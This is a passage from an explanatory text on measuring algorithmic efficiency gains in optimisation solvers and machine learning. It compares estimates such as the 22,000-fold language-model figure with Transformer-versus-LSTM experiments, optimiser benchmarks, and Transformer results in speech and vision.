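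*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, a later study by Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), gives a much lower rate. It estimates that algorithms improved about 50-fold over two decades for mixed-integer problems and 9-fold for linear ones, where no quantity has to be a whole number. The yearly factors are only 1.2 and 1.1. Progress may have slowed, but the method also affects the estimate. The averages leave out problems that the old solvers couldn't finish, and one benchmark set contained 149 that no old solver finished within 24 hours. If such problems are counted as taking the full time limit, the average depends on how many there are and how long the limit is. Koch and colleagues conclude that in this way "any speed-up factor can be attained".

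An older comparison they cite found a 68-fold speed-up between the 1991 and 2007 versions of one solver, whereas a doubling every 13 months would give about 28,000-fold. The 68-fold figure is certainly too low, because the 1991 version ran out of time on 85% of the problems in the wider test set, but the correct figure can't be calculated from problems that version never solved.

### Why the rates differ

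OpenAI suggests that in some AI research, a new capability first takes a great deal of compute, and refinements then greatly reduce the amount needed. The Dota 2 result fits this pattern well, and optimisation offers some support. Koch and colleagues describe a linear problem with 29 million variables that no solver could handle when it appeared in 2008. In 2009 one solver finished it in 139 days, and they call that first year's progress "infinite". A decade or so later it took 16.5 hours, a 200-fold speed-up, or about 1.7-fold a year, including gains from better hardware.

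But large gains can also come late. Mixed-integer programming was already an old field when a new version of one commercial solver ran almost ten times as fast as the previous version. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), the developers had finally put a backlog of known theory into practice. A recent problem is more likely to have inefficiency left to remove, but its age alone isn't enough to predict the size or timing of the next improvement.

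The chosen level of performance also matters, although the translation results can't show how much. GNMT's score was harder to reach than Seq2Seq's, but its gains were also measured over a shorter period, so either difference could explain the higher yearly rate. Solvers provide clearer evidence. Between 1997 and 2002, one mixed-integer solver became about 12 times as fast on a broad set of problems, and 528 times as fast on those that had taken the older version over 27 hours. Grace found a similar but weaker pattern in competitions on Boolean satisfiability, where a program must decide whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Solving times fell by 9% a year for problems that had taken less than a second and by 24% a year for those that had taken over 100 seconds.

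The effect of research effort is harder to test, because Hernandez and Brown had no figures for it. Image classification, which a large community studied, improved more slowly than Go or Dota 2, where the gains came mostly from single groups. The opposite would be expected if the number of researchers were the main influence. However, those groups could use far more compute per person, which a count of researchers doesn't measure. Chess developers often credit shared open-source code with a burst of progress, but Grace could not find such a burst in the ratings.

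Selection probably explains much of the speed of the measured gains, but less of their spread. People tend to measure progress where they have already noticed it. Grace therefore trusts regular competitions more than histories written afterwards. In satisfiability competitions, the average time to solve problems that came from industry or were made by hand fell by 19% a year between 2007 and 2011. By contrast, a survey of problems that a researcher had picked to illustrate progress includes one that took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, on unspecified hardware.

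Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this bias. In 2010, the US president's science advisers had said that algorithms had improved faster than processors in many areas. Sherry and Thompson objected that the evidence came only from linear solvers. They compiled 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 papers, with each family made up of exact methods for the same problem. They calculated how the number of steps had fallen for 110 of the families, based on how the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

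Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because the first method took exponentially more steps as the problem grew and a later one did not. The median rate rose with the size of the problem, from 6% a year for a thousand items to 15% for a million and 28% for a billion.

These proportions don't carry over directly to AI. Some families may not have improved because their algorithms were already provably the best possible, whereas nobody has proved that about a method of training translation models. Textbooks also favour important problems, so this sample is selective too. Still, if Sherry and Thompson had looked at only a few well-known successes, they would have missed the half that barely improved. Hernandez and Brown's tasks were all well-known successes, so their sample is a poor guide to the average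 task.

### Which gains other tasks could share

The Transformer is the most portable of the improvements measured here. Nothing in it is specific to French or to translation, and developers soon applied it to many other kinds of data. Its gain on another task may not be a factor of 61, however, because the gain also depends on how good the older methods for that task were.

AlphaZero's method carried over in a more limited way. Silver and colleagues used almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, with no tuning for each game. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and then lost none of 100 games against it. But a network trained for chess cannot play Go well (*Learning to Play*, 2026), so each game needed its own training run. Chess also did not provide a second measurement of the eightfold gain, because Stockfish relied on rules and weights that experts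 had refined over many years, and there was no earlier training run of the same kind to compare with AlphaZero's.

Most of the Dota 2 saving would not transfer to another project, because it came from knowing the final code, settings and version of the game in advance, and another project would have to discover its own. Surgery is the part that others could reuse, and Berner and colleagues recommend it for long projects whose conditions keep changing. They estimate that restarting after each of the twenty major changes would have extended the work from ten months to forty. The fivefold gain does not include this benefit, because Rerun saved compute by not needing surgery.

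## The 22,000-fold estimate for language models

For language models, Ho and colleagues fitted one formula to a large collection of published results from 2012 to 2023, instead of comparing pairs of systems. The formula included the date as a variable, and the fit showed that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. That pace, sustained from 2014 to 2023, amounts to an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Later experiments suggest that much of this gain appears only when models are trained with large amounts of compute and compared with old methods.

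### A scaling law with a time term

The data came from about 200 papers and from 25 models that Ho and colleagues tested themselves. Each model had a loss on at least one of three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and the third the Penn Treebank. Of more than 400 models, 231 had the loss, date, parameter count and training set size needed for the fit.

Ho and colleagues took the scaling law introduced earlier, with N for parameters and D for training tokens, and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, each growing at a steady rate:

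L = E + a/(N × e^(n×t))ᵅ + b/(D × e^(d×t))ᵝ

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the two growth rates. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the combined rate n + d. The coefficients that Ho and colleagues gave in the first version of the paper imply an n of about 0.06 and a d of about 0.90. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year, and doubles in just under nine months. The fit can't separate the two rates, because a higher estimate of n goes with a lower estimate of d, and only their sum is distinguishable from zero. So although the estimate of d is much larger, the fit doesn't show that nearly all the progress came from getting more out of the data.

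The published version's preferred formula gives a halving time of 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3). Pooling the formulas tested gives 7.5 months (95% interval 1.7 to 22.5). The 22,000-fold total matches the 7.5-month figure, which allows 14.4 doublings in nine years. Small changes in the rate compound, so the total is far less certain than the halving time. A halving time of eight months would give about 12,000, one of 6.1 months about 210,000, and one of 22.5 months only 28.

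Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct check. They found later models with about the same loss as a well-known earlier one and compared their compute. The compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, halved every 5.9 months, while for Megatron-LM, another 2019 model, it halved every 14.9 months.

They warn that no pair of models in their collection shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Nobody in 2014 spent a 2023 budget on 2014 methods, so the 22,000-fold estimate is extrapolated from a yearly rate. That rate also includes any improvement in training data, which the method can't distinguish from better algorithms.

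### Developers with different methods

The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers differ, and that those with better methods probably also use more data and compute. Suppose the best-funded developers have both the largest datasets and the best methods. Their models do well for both reasons, but the formula includes only the dataset, so the fit attributes the whole advantage to data. It therefore overestimates how much extra data helps. A year of better methods then appears equivalent to less extra data than it really was, so the estimate of progress is too low.

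The opposite bias is also possible. A developer with excellent methods may already have the leading model with a modest dataset and see no reason to collect more data. If that is common, good methods tend to be used with small datasets, which makes progress look faster than it is.

Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dates and dataset sizes from the collection, but with invented differences in quality between developers. True progress in data efficiency was set at 45% a year. The fit estimated 16.5% a year when methods and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed size of the differences between developers.

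Whitfill's only evidence on the size of the real bias is a comparison of exponents. Experiments that hold the method fixed put β, the exponent on data, at about 0.37, whereas the fit by Ho and colleagues put it at about 0.04. The rate of progress is the coefficient on time divided by this exponent, so using 0.37 would reduce the estimated rate to about a ninth. This suggests that the fit overstated progress, whereas the story about well-funded developers predicts that it understated progress.

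Whitfill calls this a first pass, and it is probably much too pessimistic. The factor of nine applies to the rate of exponential growth, so it would turn 22,000 into its ninth root, about 3. A threefold gain in nine years is hard to believe when the Transformer alone needed 61 times less compute to match an older translation system. Part of the difference also has a less damaging explanation, which is that the preferred formula leaves out E, the irreducible loss. Total loss falls more slowly than its reducible part, so leaving out E makes the exponent smaller, but it shrinks the coefficient on time in about the same proportion and hardly changes their ratio. Ho and colleagues got similar exponents from a version that included E, but that fit put E close to zero on the Wikipedia text, so it is a weak test.

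Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. The error bars on the published estimates Ho collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's own guess was 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That guess covers all of training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason or follow instructions, so it is not simply a revision of the eight-month figure.

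Ho also found the guess of ten-fold a year puzzling. Nearly six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, so that rate would compound to about a million-fold gain. Yet the designs of the two models are not very different. Ho thinks better training data explains a good part of the discrepancy. The other possible explanation is a few changes whose gains grow with compute.

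### Removing parts of a small Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablations on a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer trained on web text, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from a change in how and where the network rescales its internal signals. The AdamW optimiser gave a 1.67-fold gain over plain gradient descent, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function gave 1.17-fold. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

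They then reverted four of these components at once to approximate the 2017 Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that this "Retro" Transformer would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Multiplying the gains also predicts that the modern Transformer would have a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, the design that came before the Transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

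The product overshoots by a factor of 2.7 in both comparisons, so the two shortfalls are not independent. The overlap lies among the four small changes, and the step from the LSTM to the early Transformer adds almost nothing to it. The size of the overlap also depends on how one reads the runs. Lines fitted through models of many sizes give gains of 1.33 and 7.9, while individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9, and 2.7 is much closer to the predicted 3.55. The earlier example of a Model T engine in a modern car shows why an overshoot is plausible, but one small experiment can't establish how large it usually is.

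Either way, the gains at this scale are modest. Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other research for three improvements they had not tested: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters on each token, 3-fold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives about 76-fold, which is 290 times less than 22,000.

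### The Transformer's growing advantage

To see whether scale could close the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted a line through the best results at each budget. With an irreducible loss of 1.9, the lines are:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Modern Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

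The Transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Solving each line for C gives the compute needed to reach a chosen loss. For a loss of 5.3, which is 3.4 above the irreducible level, the LSTM needs (39.7/3.4)^(1/0.067), or about 8.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The Transformer needs (86.2/3.4)^(1/0.093), or about 1.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a gain of about 7-fold. For a loss of 4.4, the LSTM needs 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the Transformer needs 3.4 × 10¹⁶, a gain of about 25-fold. Gundlach and colleagues report gains of 7.9 and 29; the difference comes from rounding in the published exponents.

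The gain grows as a power of compute, as the earlier formula for lines of different slope implies. It is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute budget rather than the LSTM's. Each tenfold increase in C makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger, even without any improvement to the Transformer itself.

The small changes made since 2017, by contrast, barely affected the scaling exponent. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, so the gain from those changes stays nearly constant as compute grows. Switching optimisers also made little difference to the exponent. This is why Gundlach and colleagues divide progress into many small, constant gains and a few large ones that grow with compute.

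### Balancing parameters against data

Besides the Transformer, they identify one other scale-dependent improvement, a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that favoured large models over large datasets. For every tenfold increase in compute, the rule was to make the model about 5.4 times larger and the dataset only 1.9 times larger. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. The newer rule is named after Chinchilla, the model they trained with it.

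Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain by assuming the Chinchilla law is true and working out how much compute a developer wastes by following the Kaplan rule. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.5 at 10¹⁷ FLOP and almost none at 10¹⁹, where the two rules agree. The gain then rises to 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The Kaplan rule therefore wasted little compute at the budgets Kaplan and colleagues used in their experiments, and the waste became large only when developers applied the rule to much larger models.

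Ho and colleagues had estimated a smaller gain, from 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2 to 4-fold for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. At PaLM's budget of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives about 26-fold. But following the Kaplan rule exactly at that budget would have produced a model with more than two trillion parameters. Putting PaLM's actual size and dataset into the Chinchilla law gives a gain of a little under 4-fold. The historical gain depends on what developers actually did, which Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge is unknown to outsiders for many models.

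### From small runs to 2023 budgets

Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The table shows how the gain over the LSTM builds up.

| Point of comparison | Newer method | Gain over the LSTM | How far it relies on extended lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of 5.3 | Modern Transformer | 7.9 | Within the range of the runs |
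| Loss of 4.4 | Modern Transformer | 29 | LSTM line extended about tenfold |
| 2017 budgets | Transformer | about 77 | Both lines extended |
| 2023 budget | Early Transformer, Kaplan rule | 352 | Both lines extended |
| 2023 budget | Early Transformer, Chinchilla rule | 1,309 | Both lines extended |
| 2023 budget | All improvements counted | 3,360 | Both lines extended |

The 352-fold gain is smaller than the two lines alone would suggest because it describes a Transformer trained less efficiently under the Kaplan rule. Correcting the balance between model size and training data multiplies the gain by 3.7, and the constant improvements, including a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts, multiply it by another 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of the total.

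That total has changed a lot between versions of the paper. Forethought quotes 21,400 from an earlier version, which extrapolated to a larger budget of around 10²³ FLOP. In a 2026 conference abstract, Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930. Their latest total, 3,360, is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 they set out to explain. They suggest that better data, better tokenisation, errors in the exponents or many small untested improvements could account for the difference. They also treat both totals as covering 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues extrapolated over only nine years, from 2014.

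The two studies disagree much more about the Transformer itself. Ho and colleagues estimate a nearly constant gain, 8.4-fold for a budget of 10²² FLOP and 9.6-fold for 10²⁵, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of over 1,000-fold. (Gundlach and colleagues also attribute a 60-fold estimate to Ho and colleagues, but that is Hernandez and Brown's translation result, which Ho and colleagues cite.) The disagreement is largely due to Ho and colleagues' method, which let the Transformer lower the loss by a fixed percentage but gave it the same exponents as every other design, so its estimated advantage could barely grow with compute.

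### Growth that depends on the reference algorithm

Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of models that all use the same design, a modern Transformer with mixture-of-experts. Each year's model uses 4.1 times as much compute as the last, which is the historical growth rate for notable models. Measured against the LSTM, the efficiency gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or about 1.7, each year, using the rounded exponents above. They report growth of about 63% a year. Suppose the reference algorithm is instead a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters on every token. If mixture-of-experts always halves the compute needed, the two designs have the same exponent, so the gain stays at 2 every year and its growth rate is 0%.

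Both growth rates correctly describe the same models, but a developer who already uses Transformers can't use the 63% rate to estimate how much less compute training will take next year. That estimate requires a current reference algorithm.

Holding compute fixed removes the growth that comes only from scaling. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the earlier version of the paper gave a total gain of 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. Forethought spreads this gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets a doubling time of about 13 months. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) spreads it over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the step from the LSTM to the Transformer.

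Gundlach compared this rate with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The dataset stays the same, and every record comes with its code and timing. From GPT-2 in 2019 to the records of 2026, the compute needed fell about 1.6-fold a year. Gundlach calls the match with 1.58 suspiciously close, and it is partly luck, because only the 1.58 includes the arrival of the Transformer. From 2019 to 2023, the period both cover, the paper's experiments account for a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. Some speedrun tricks may work only on small models, but Gundlach also thinks the experiments probably missed some real improvements.

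The 0% in the example depends on the gain from mixture-of-experts being constant, which Forethought disputes. It cites two later papers, one reporting a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both, the gain rises with compute, so the two sizes can't both be right, because the larger gain is at the smaller compute budget. If the papers are right that the gain rises, the series would also show some growth when measured against a dense Transformer. Using 7 instead of 2 would also raise the total for 2023 from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, which is closer to the estimate of Ho and colleagues, and would make even more of the progress scale-dependent.

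### How firm the extrapolation is

The final experiments together took three days on eight chips. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP. According to the fitted line, an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match an early Transformer trained on a 2023 compute budget. The estimate therefore extrapolates the LSTM line by another eight orders of magnitude and the Transformer line by about five.

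The two exponents differ by only 0.026, so a slight error in either slope greatly changes the total over such a wide range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered that difference by 25%, keeping the LSTM's measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range includes the 22,000-fold estimate, but totals near its low end would leave most of that estimate unexplained. In every case they tried, the two scale-dependent improvements still made up most of the gain they could account for.

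The LSTM's slope is less certain than the Transformer's. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so there may be better LSTM settings that nobody has found. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, was standard for LSTMs when datasets were small. When Gundlach and colleagues removed it, the loss of one LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9, about the same improvement as the fitted line predicts from eight times the compute, so they left it out. A similar discovery that helped only large LSTMs would make the LSTM's line steeper and the Transformer's advantage smaller.

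Other choices may have understated the Transformer's advantage. The runs used passages of 128 tokens. Ho and colleagues point out that the advantage is probably larger on passages of over a thousand tokens, because Transformers are better at using distant text.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. Loss is a poor measure of data improvements because it depends on the test text, and a better dataset may change both the slope and the position of the line. Anson Ho adds that models became more capable in the year before the 2026 essay without much growth in training compute. Better data might explain that, whereas improvements that take effect only as compute budgets grow can't. Ho still gives the experiments considerable weight, partly because there was already evidence that some designs scale better than others.

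### Byrnes's reading and the replies

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, builds on these results and calls the eight-month halving time mostly an artifact of the method. In Byrnes's hypothetical example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. If developers adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only their budget, Byrnes argues, the method of Ho and colleagues would still find an extra tenfold improvement. Byrnes guesses that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. The guess excludes gains from better data, techniques for handling long texts and software that makes better use of the chips.

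In the first version of the essay, Byrnes put the gain at 3 to 5. He raised it after a commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. The commenter estimated that one of them, an optimiser called Muon, is worth about a factor of 2. One of the paper's authors replied that the study covers only 2012 to 2023 and did not try to include such techniques. That answers the complaint about the paper, but it also means the paper can't support a low estimate for the years after 2023.

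The same commenter compared three model families on a test of common-sense sentence completion. Gopher, which DeepMind built in 2021, matched the scores of two public model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter thought this showed unpublished improvements in method. Byrnes answered that DeepMind also had about twenty times as much text from books. Either way, the example supports Whitfill's objection, because a formula that treats all developers in a given year as having the same methods can't represent an older model from a rich laboratory that is ten times as efficient as newer public ones.

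Another commenter doubted that the method of Ho and colleagues would make the mistake Byrnes describes, because their data include many Transformers of different sizes and from different years. If later Transformers were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fit should show no progress among them, even if their lead over the LSTM had grown. This objection is right in principle, and Byrnes's thought experiment is too simple to describe the fit. But the commenter added that date and compute rise together so closely in the data that their effects are hard to separate. The fit also includes 127 models that are not Transformers and uses the same exponents for every model, so an advantage that comes from a steeper slope has to appear in another term, possibly the time term.

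Ho and colleagues tried to check this by leaving out the Transformers, but the remaining data were too noisy to give a usable halving time. They also fitted formulas whose exponents change over time, as would happen if newer designs scaled better. On models held out of the fit, these formulas explained 88% to 91% of the variation, compared with about 91% for the preferred formula. A steady improvement in methods and a change in slope fit the published results about equally well, so deciding between them will take training runs with much more compute than anyone has yet used on an LSTM.

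## The same improvement tested on different tasks

Each measurement so far follows a single task. If translation improved faster than image classification, researchers may have found more improvements for translation, and each improvement might still help both tasks equally. Measuring portability requires testing one improvement on several tasks. Researchers have done this most carefully for optimisers, and less thoroughly for the Transformer and better training data.

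### One optimiser, eight workloads

An optimiser is the rule that changes a network's parameters after each batch of examples. The rule does not depend on whether the examples are pictures or text, so its gains should carry over between tasks better than most efficiency gains. AlgoPerf is a public benchmark for checking this. Dahl and colleagues introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) because they thought the lack of a convincing way to compare training methods had stalled progress on them. For each task, the organisers fix the network, the data and the chips, and measure how long a method takes to reach a target score. Entrants can change the update rule, the choice of examples and the batch size.

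*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first competition, in which ten teams entered 18 methods. The main contest let each method adapt a little to each task. Each team supplied one range of settings for all eight tasks, and the organisers tried five settings from that range on each task and counted only the fastest. They repeated this five times with different random starting points and took the median time. A method that didn't reach the target within the time limit got an infinite time for that task.

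The table compares two entries with the baseline, a tuned variant of Adam. Distributed Shampoo, the winner, accounts for how parameters in the same layer affect one another, whereas Adam scales the change to each parameter separately. Schedule-Free AdamW averages the parameters over training, which removes the need to lower the learning rate on a schedule. Each gain is the baseline's time divided by the method's time, so a figure below 1 means the method was slower.

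| Workload | Network | Distributed Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting clicks on adverts | DLRM | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | U-Net | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | ResNet-50 | target missed | target missed |
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | Vision Transformer | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Transcribing speech | Conformer | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Transcribing speech | DeepSpeech | 1.0 | 0.8 |
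| Predicting properties of molecules | Graph network | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Translation | Transformer | 1.1 | 2.6 |

On average, Shampoo took 28% less time than the baseline and Schedule-Free AdamW took 27% less, a gain of about 1.4 times for each. (The averages count ResNet-50 as a tie, because the baseline missed that target too.) But the two methods did well on different workloads. Shampoo more than halved the time for the Vision Transformer but barely helped with translation. Schedule-Free AdamW needed well under half the baseline's time for translation. Five entries were fastest on at least one workload, and no entry reached all eight targets.

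Gains can also vary between networks trained on the same task. The two speech networks learn from the same recordings, but Schedule-Free AdamW roughly matched the baseline on one and was slower on the other. A small change to a network can matter too. The organisers also ran workload variants that entrants had not seen. For MRI, they changed the activation function, which sets how strongly each unit responds to its input, and made the target slightly easier. Shampoo's gain rose from 1.5 to 2.3, while Schedule-Free AdamW's fell from 1.8 to 1.2.

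AlgoPerf ranks methods by how close they come to the fastest entry's time on each workload, not by their average gain. A method that takes r times as long as the fastest entry scores (4 − r)/3 on that workload, so the fastest method scores 1 and one that takes twice as long scores 0.67. A method scores 0 if it misses the target or takes more than four times as long. Its overall score is the average over all the workloads. The organisers compute this as the area under a curve, scaled so that the maximum is 1. The curve shows, for each τ from 1 to 4, the share of workloads on which the method finished within τ times the fastest entry's time.

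This scoring rewards reliability. An entry called CASPR Adaptive came third for average speed-up but scored below the baseline because it had valid times on only four workloads. The average speed-up generously treats a missed target as if the method had reached it just as time ran out. The AlgoPerf score depends on which other methods were entered, so a score of 0.57 can't be converted into an efficiency gain.

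### One setting for every task

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer round with 13 entries and a ninth workload, language modelling. Every entry had to use the same settings on all nine workloads, apart from the batch size. A new version of Schedule-Free AdamW won but missed three of the nine targets, including the one for language modelling. The same method written in a different software framework reached the language modelling target in about a third of the time allowed, but missed the translation target, which the winner had reached. Some of the unevenness across workloads therefore comes from the software rather than the method.

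Muon, the newer optimiser from the debate over Chinese language models, gave uneven gains across tasks. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW in the same framework, it was 1.1 times as fast on adverts, 1.2 times as fast on language modelling and translation, and 3.4 times as fast on molecules. It did not reach the MRI target or a speech target, though AdamW did. AdEMAMix, which adds a longer memory of past updates to AdamW, took about 30% less time than AdamW on language modelling but 19% more on MRI, and reached only three targets.

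Many of these failures were narrow. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10% easier, AdEMAMix rose from twelfth place to second. But the 10% change helped more on some tasks than on others. It cut the time an older Adam variant needed on adverts to about 5% of the original, but on language modelling only to about 75%.

Much of the difference between workloads comes from the settings. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimisers on every workload. They scored each run as the time limit divided by the time to the target, and averaged the scores over the nine workloads. With the best settings for each workload, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW, a variant of Adam, scored 1.51, a 31% lead for Muon. With one combination for all nine workloads, Muon scored 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99. In these tests, Muon kept its advantage only when it was tuned separately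 for each workload, and measured efficiency gains usually leave out the compute used for that tuning. The figures are approximate because Kasimbeg and colleagues extrapolated the times of some runs that had not reached the target. Muon also has more settings than NAdamW, so 100 combinations cover its possibilities less well.

The time the optimiser adds to each step also varies between tasks. Muon does extra arithmetic on each layer's parameters. In a plain implementation, this nearly doubled the time per step on the advert network, which has very large layers, but added almost nothing on the molecule network. Muon could therefore save the same number of steps on two tasks but different amounts of time.

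Other comparisons that Kasimbeg and colleagues cite suggest that optimisers like Muon also help in unrelated fields. Schaipp found that Muon and a similar method reached much lower losses than AdamW on models of physical systems, and Gorishniy and colleagues found that Muon performed most consistently across 17 tabular datasets. In language modelling, however, Wen and colleagues found that Muon did best in shorter runs but two rivals overtook it in longer ones. Whether an optimiser helps seems to carry over between tasks more reliably than how much it helps.

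### The Transformer in speech

The estimates for text suggest that the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, compared the same two designs on speech. They trained networks on up to 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict roughly the next tenth of a second of sound. The irreducible loss was the same for both designs, but the rest fell faster with compute for the Transformer (as compute to the power −0.197) than for the LSTM (−0.167).

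The Transformer's advantage grows with scale in both speech and text, but much more slowly in speech. By the formula for lines of different slope, its gain in speech grows as its compute to the power 0.197/0.167 − 1, or about 0.18, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.5. In the text experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the same increase multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

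At small sizes the LSTM was the better speech model, so the Transformer's gain at those sizes is less than 1. Anyone who had tested only small speech models would have concluded that the Transformer was worse. Droppo and Elibol expected the Transformer to become more efficient than the LSTM as models grew, if the trends continued.

This is a single study on a company's private recordings, with one learning-rate schedule for all the models. The loss measures how well a network predicts sound, and Droppo and Elibol left the question of how that relates to recognising words to later work. Gundlach and colleagues also cite evidence against a general rule that the Transformer has a steeper slope. In earlier research, some of it on translation, changing the architecture hardly changed the slope.

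### The Transformer in vision

In vision, the older design is the convolutional network, or ConvNet, such as AlexNet or ResNet-50, which slides small filters across a picture. A Vision Transformer cuts the picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) repeats the finding that Vision Transformers trained on enough pictures reached higher accuracy than large ResNets and used less compute. This result made the design popular.

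Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, objected that such comparisons often used weak ConvNets, typically the original ResNet. They trained NFNets, a family of ConvNets published at about the same time as the first Vision Transformers, on about four billion labelled pictures. They then trained the models briefly on ImageNet and compared the results with published scores for Vision Transformers.

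| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Thousand core-hours, TPU-v4 | Thousand core-hours, TPU-v3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFNet-F7+ | ConvNet | 90.3% | 110 | 250 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120 | 210 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130 | 230 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280 | over 500 |

(For the NFNet on the older chip, the paper prints 250 core-hours, which must mean 250,000.)

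At about 90.3% accuracy, the Transformer's gain over the ConvNet is 0.85 to 0.92 on the newer chip and 1.1 to 1.2 on the older one. The ConvNet does better on the newer chip because Smith and colleagues had optimised NFNets for it, but the gain is close to 1 on both chips. The comparison is rough because it counts chip time instead of operations, the Vision Transformers learned from a somewhat smaller collection of about three billion pictures, and it covers only a few networks, all near the top of the accuracy scale. Even so, an advantage as large as the one seen in text would have been obvious.

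*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) described a ConvNet that competed with leading Vision Transformers on several vision benchmarks. Its design combined changes that researchers had mostly examined one at a time. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) later tested many networks on recognising objects from fragments of their outlines. ConvNets averaged 32.5% and Vision Transformers 31.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The networks had not used equal compute, so the result is only weak evidence about efficiency.

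The contrast with text is probably due largely to what the Transformer replaced. An LSTM has to carry everything it has read in a memory of fixed size, which is a serious handicap in long passages. A ConvNet has useful assumptions about pictures built in, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. The Transformer had more room to improve on the older design where that design suited the task badly. The original Vision Transformer result and the later one can therefore both be right, since they use different reference algorithms.

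Smith and colleagues mention that using similar components for pictures and text may still be a practical advantage of the Transformer. Effective compute doesn't count this advantage because it measures only savings in compute.

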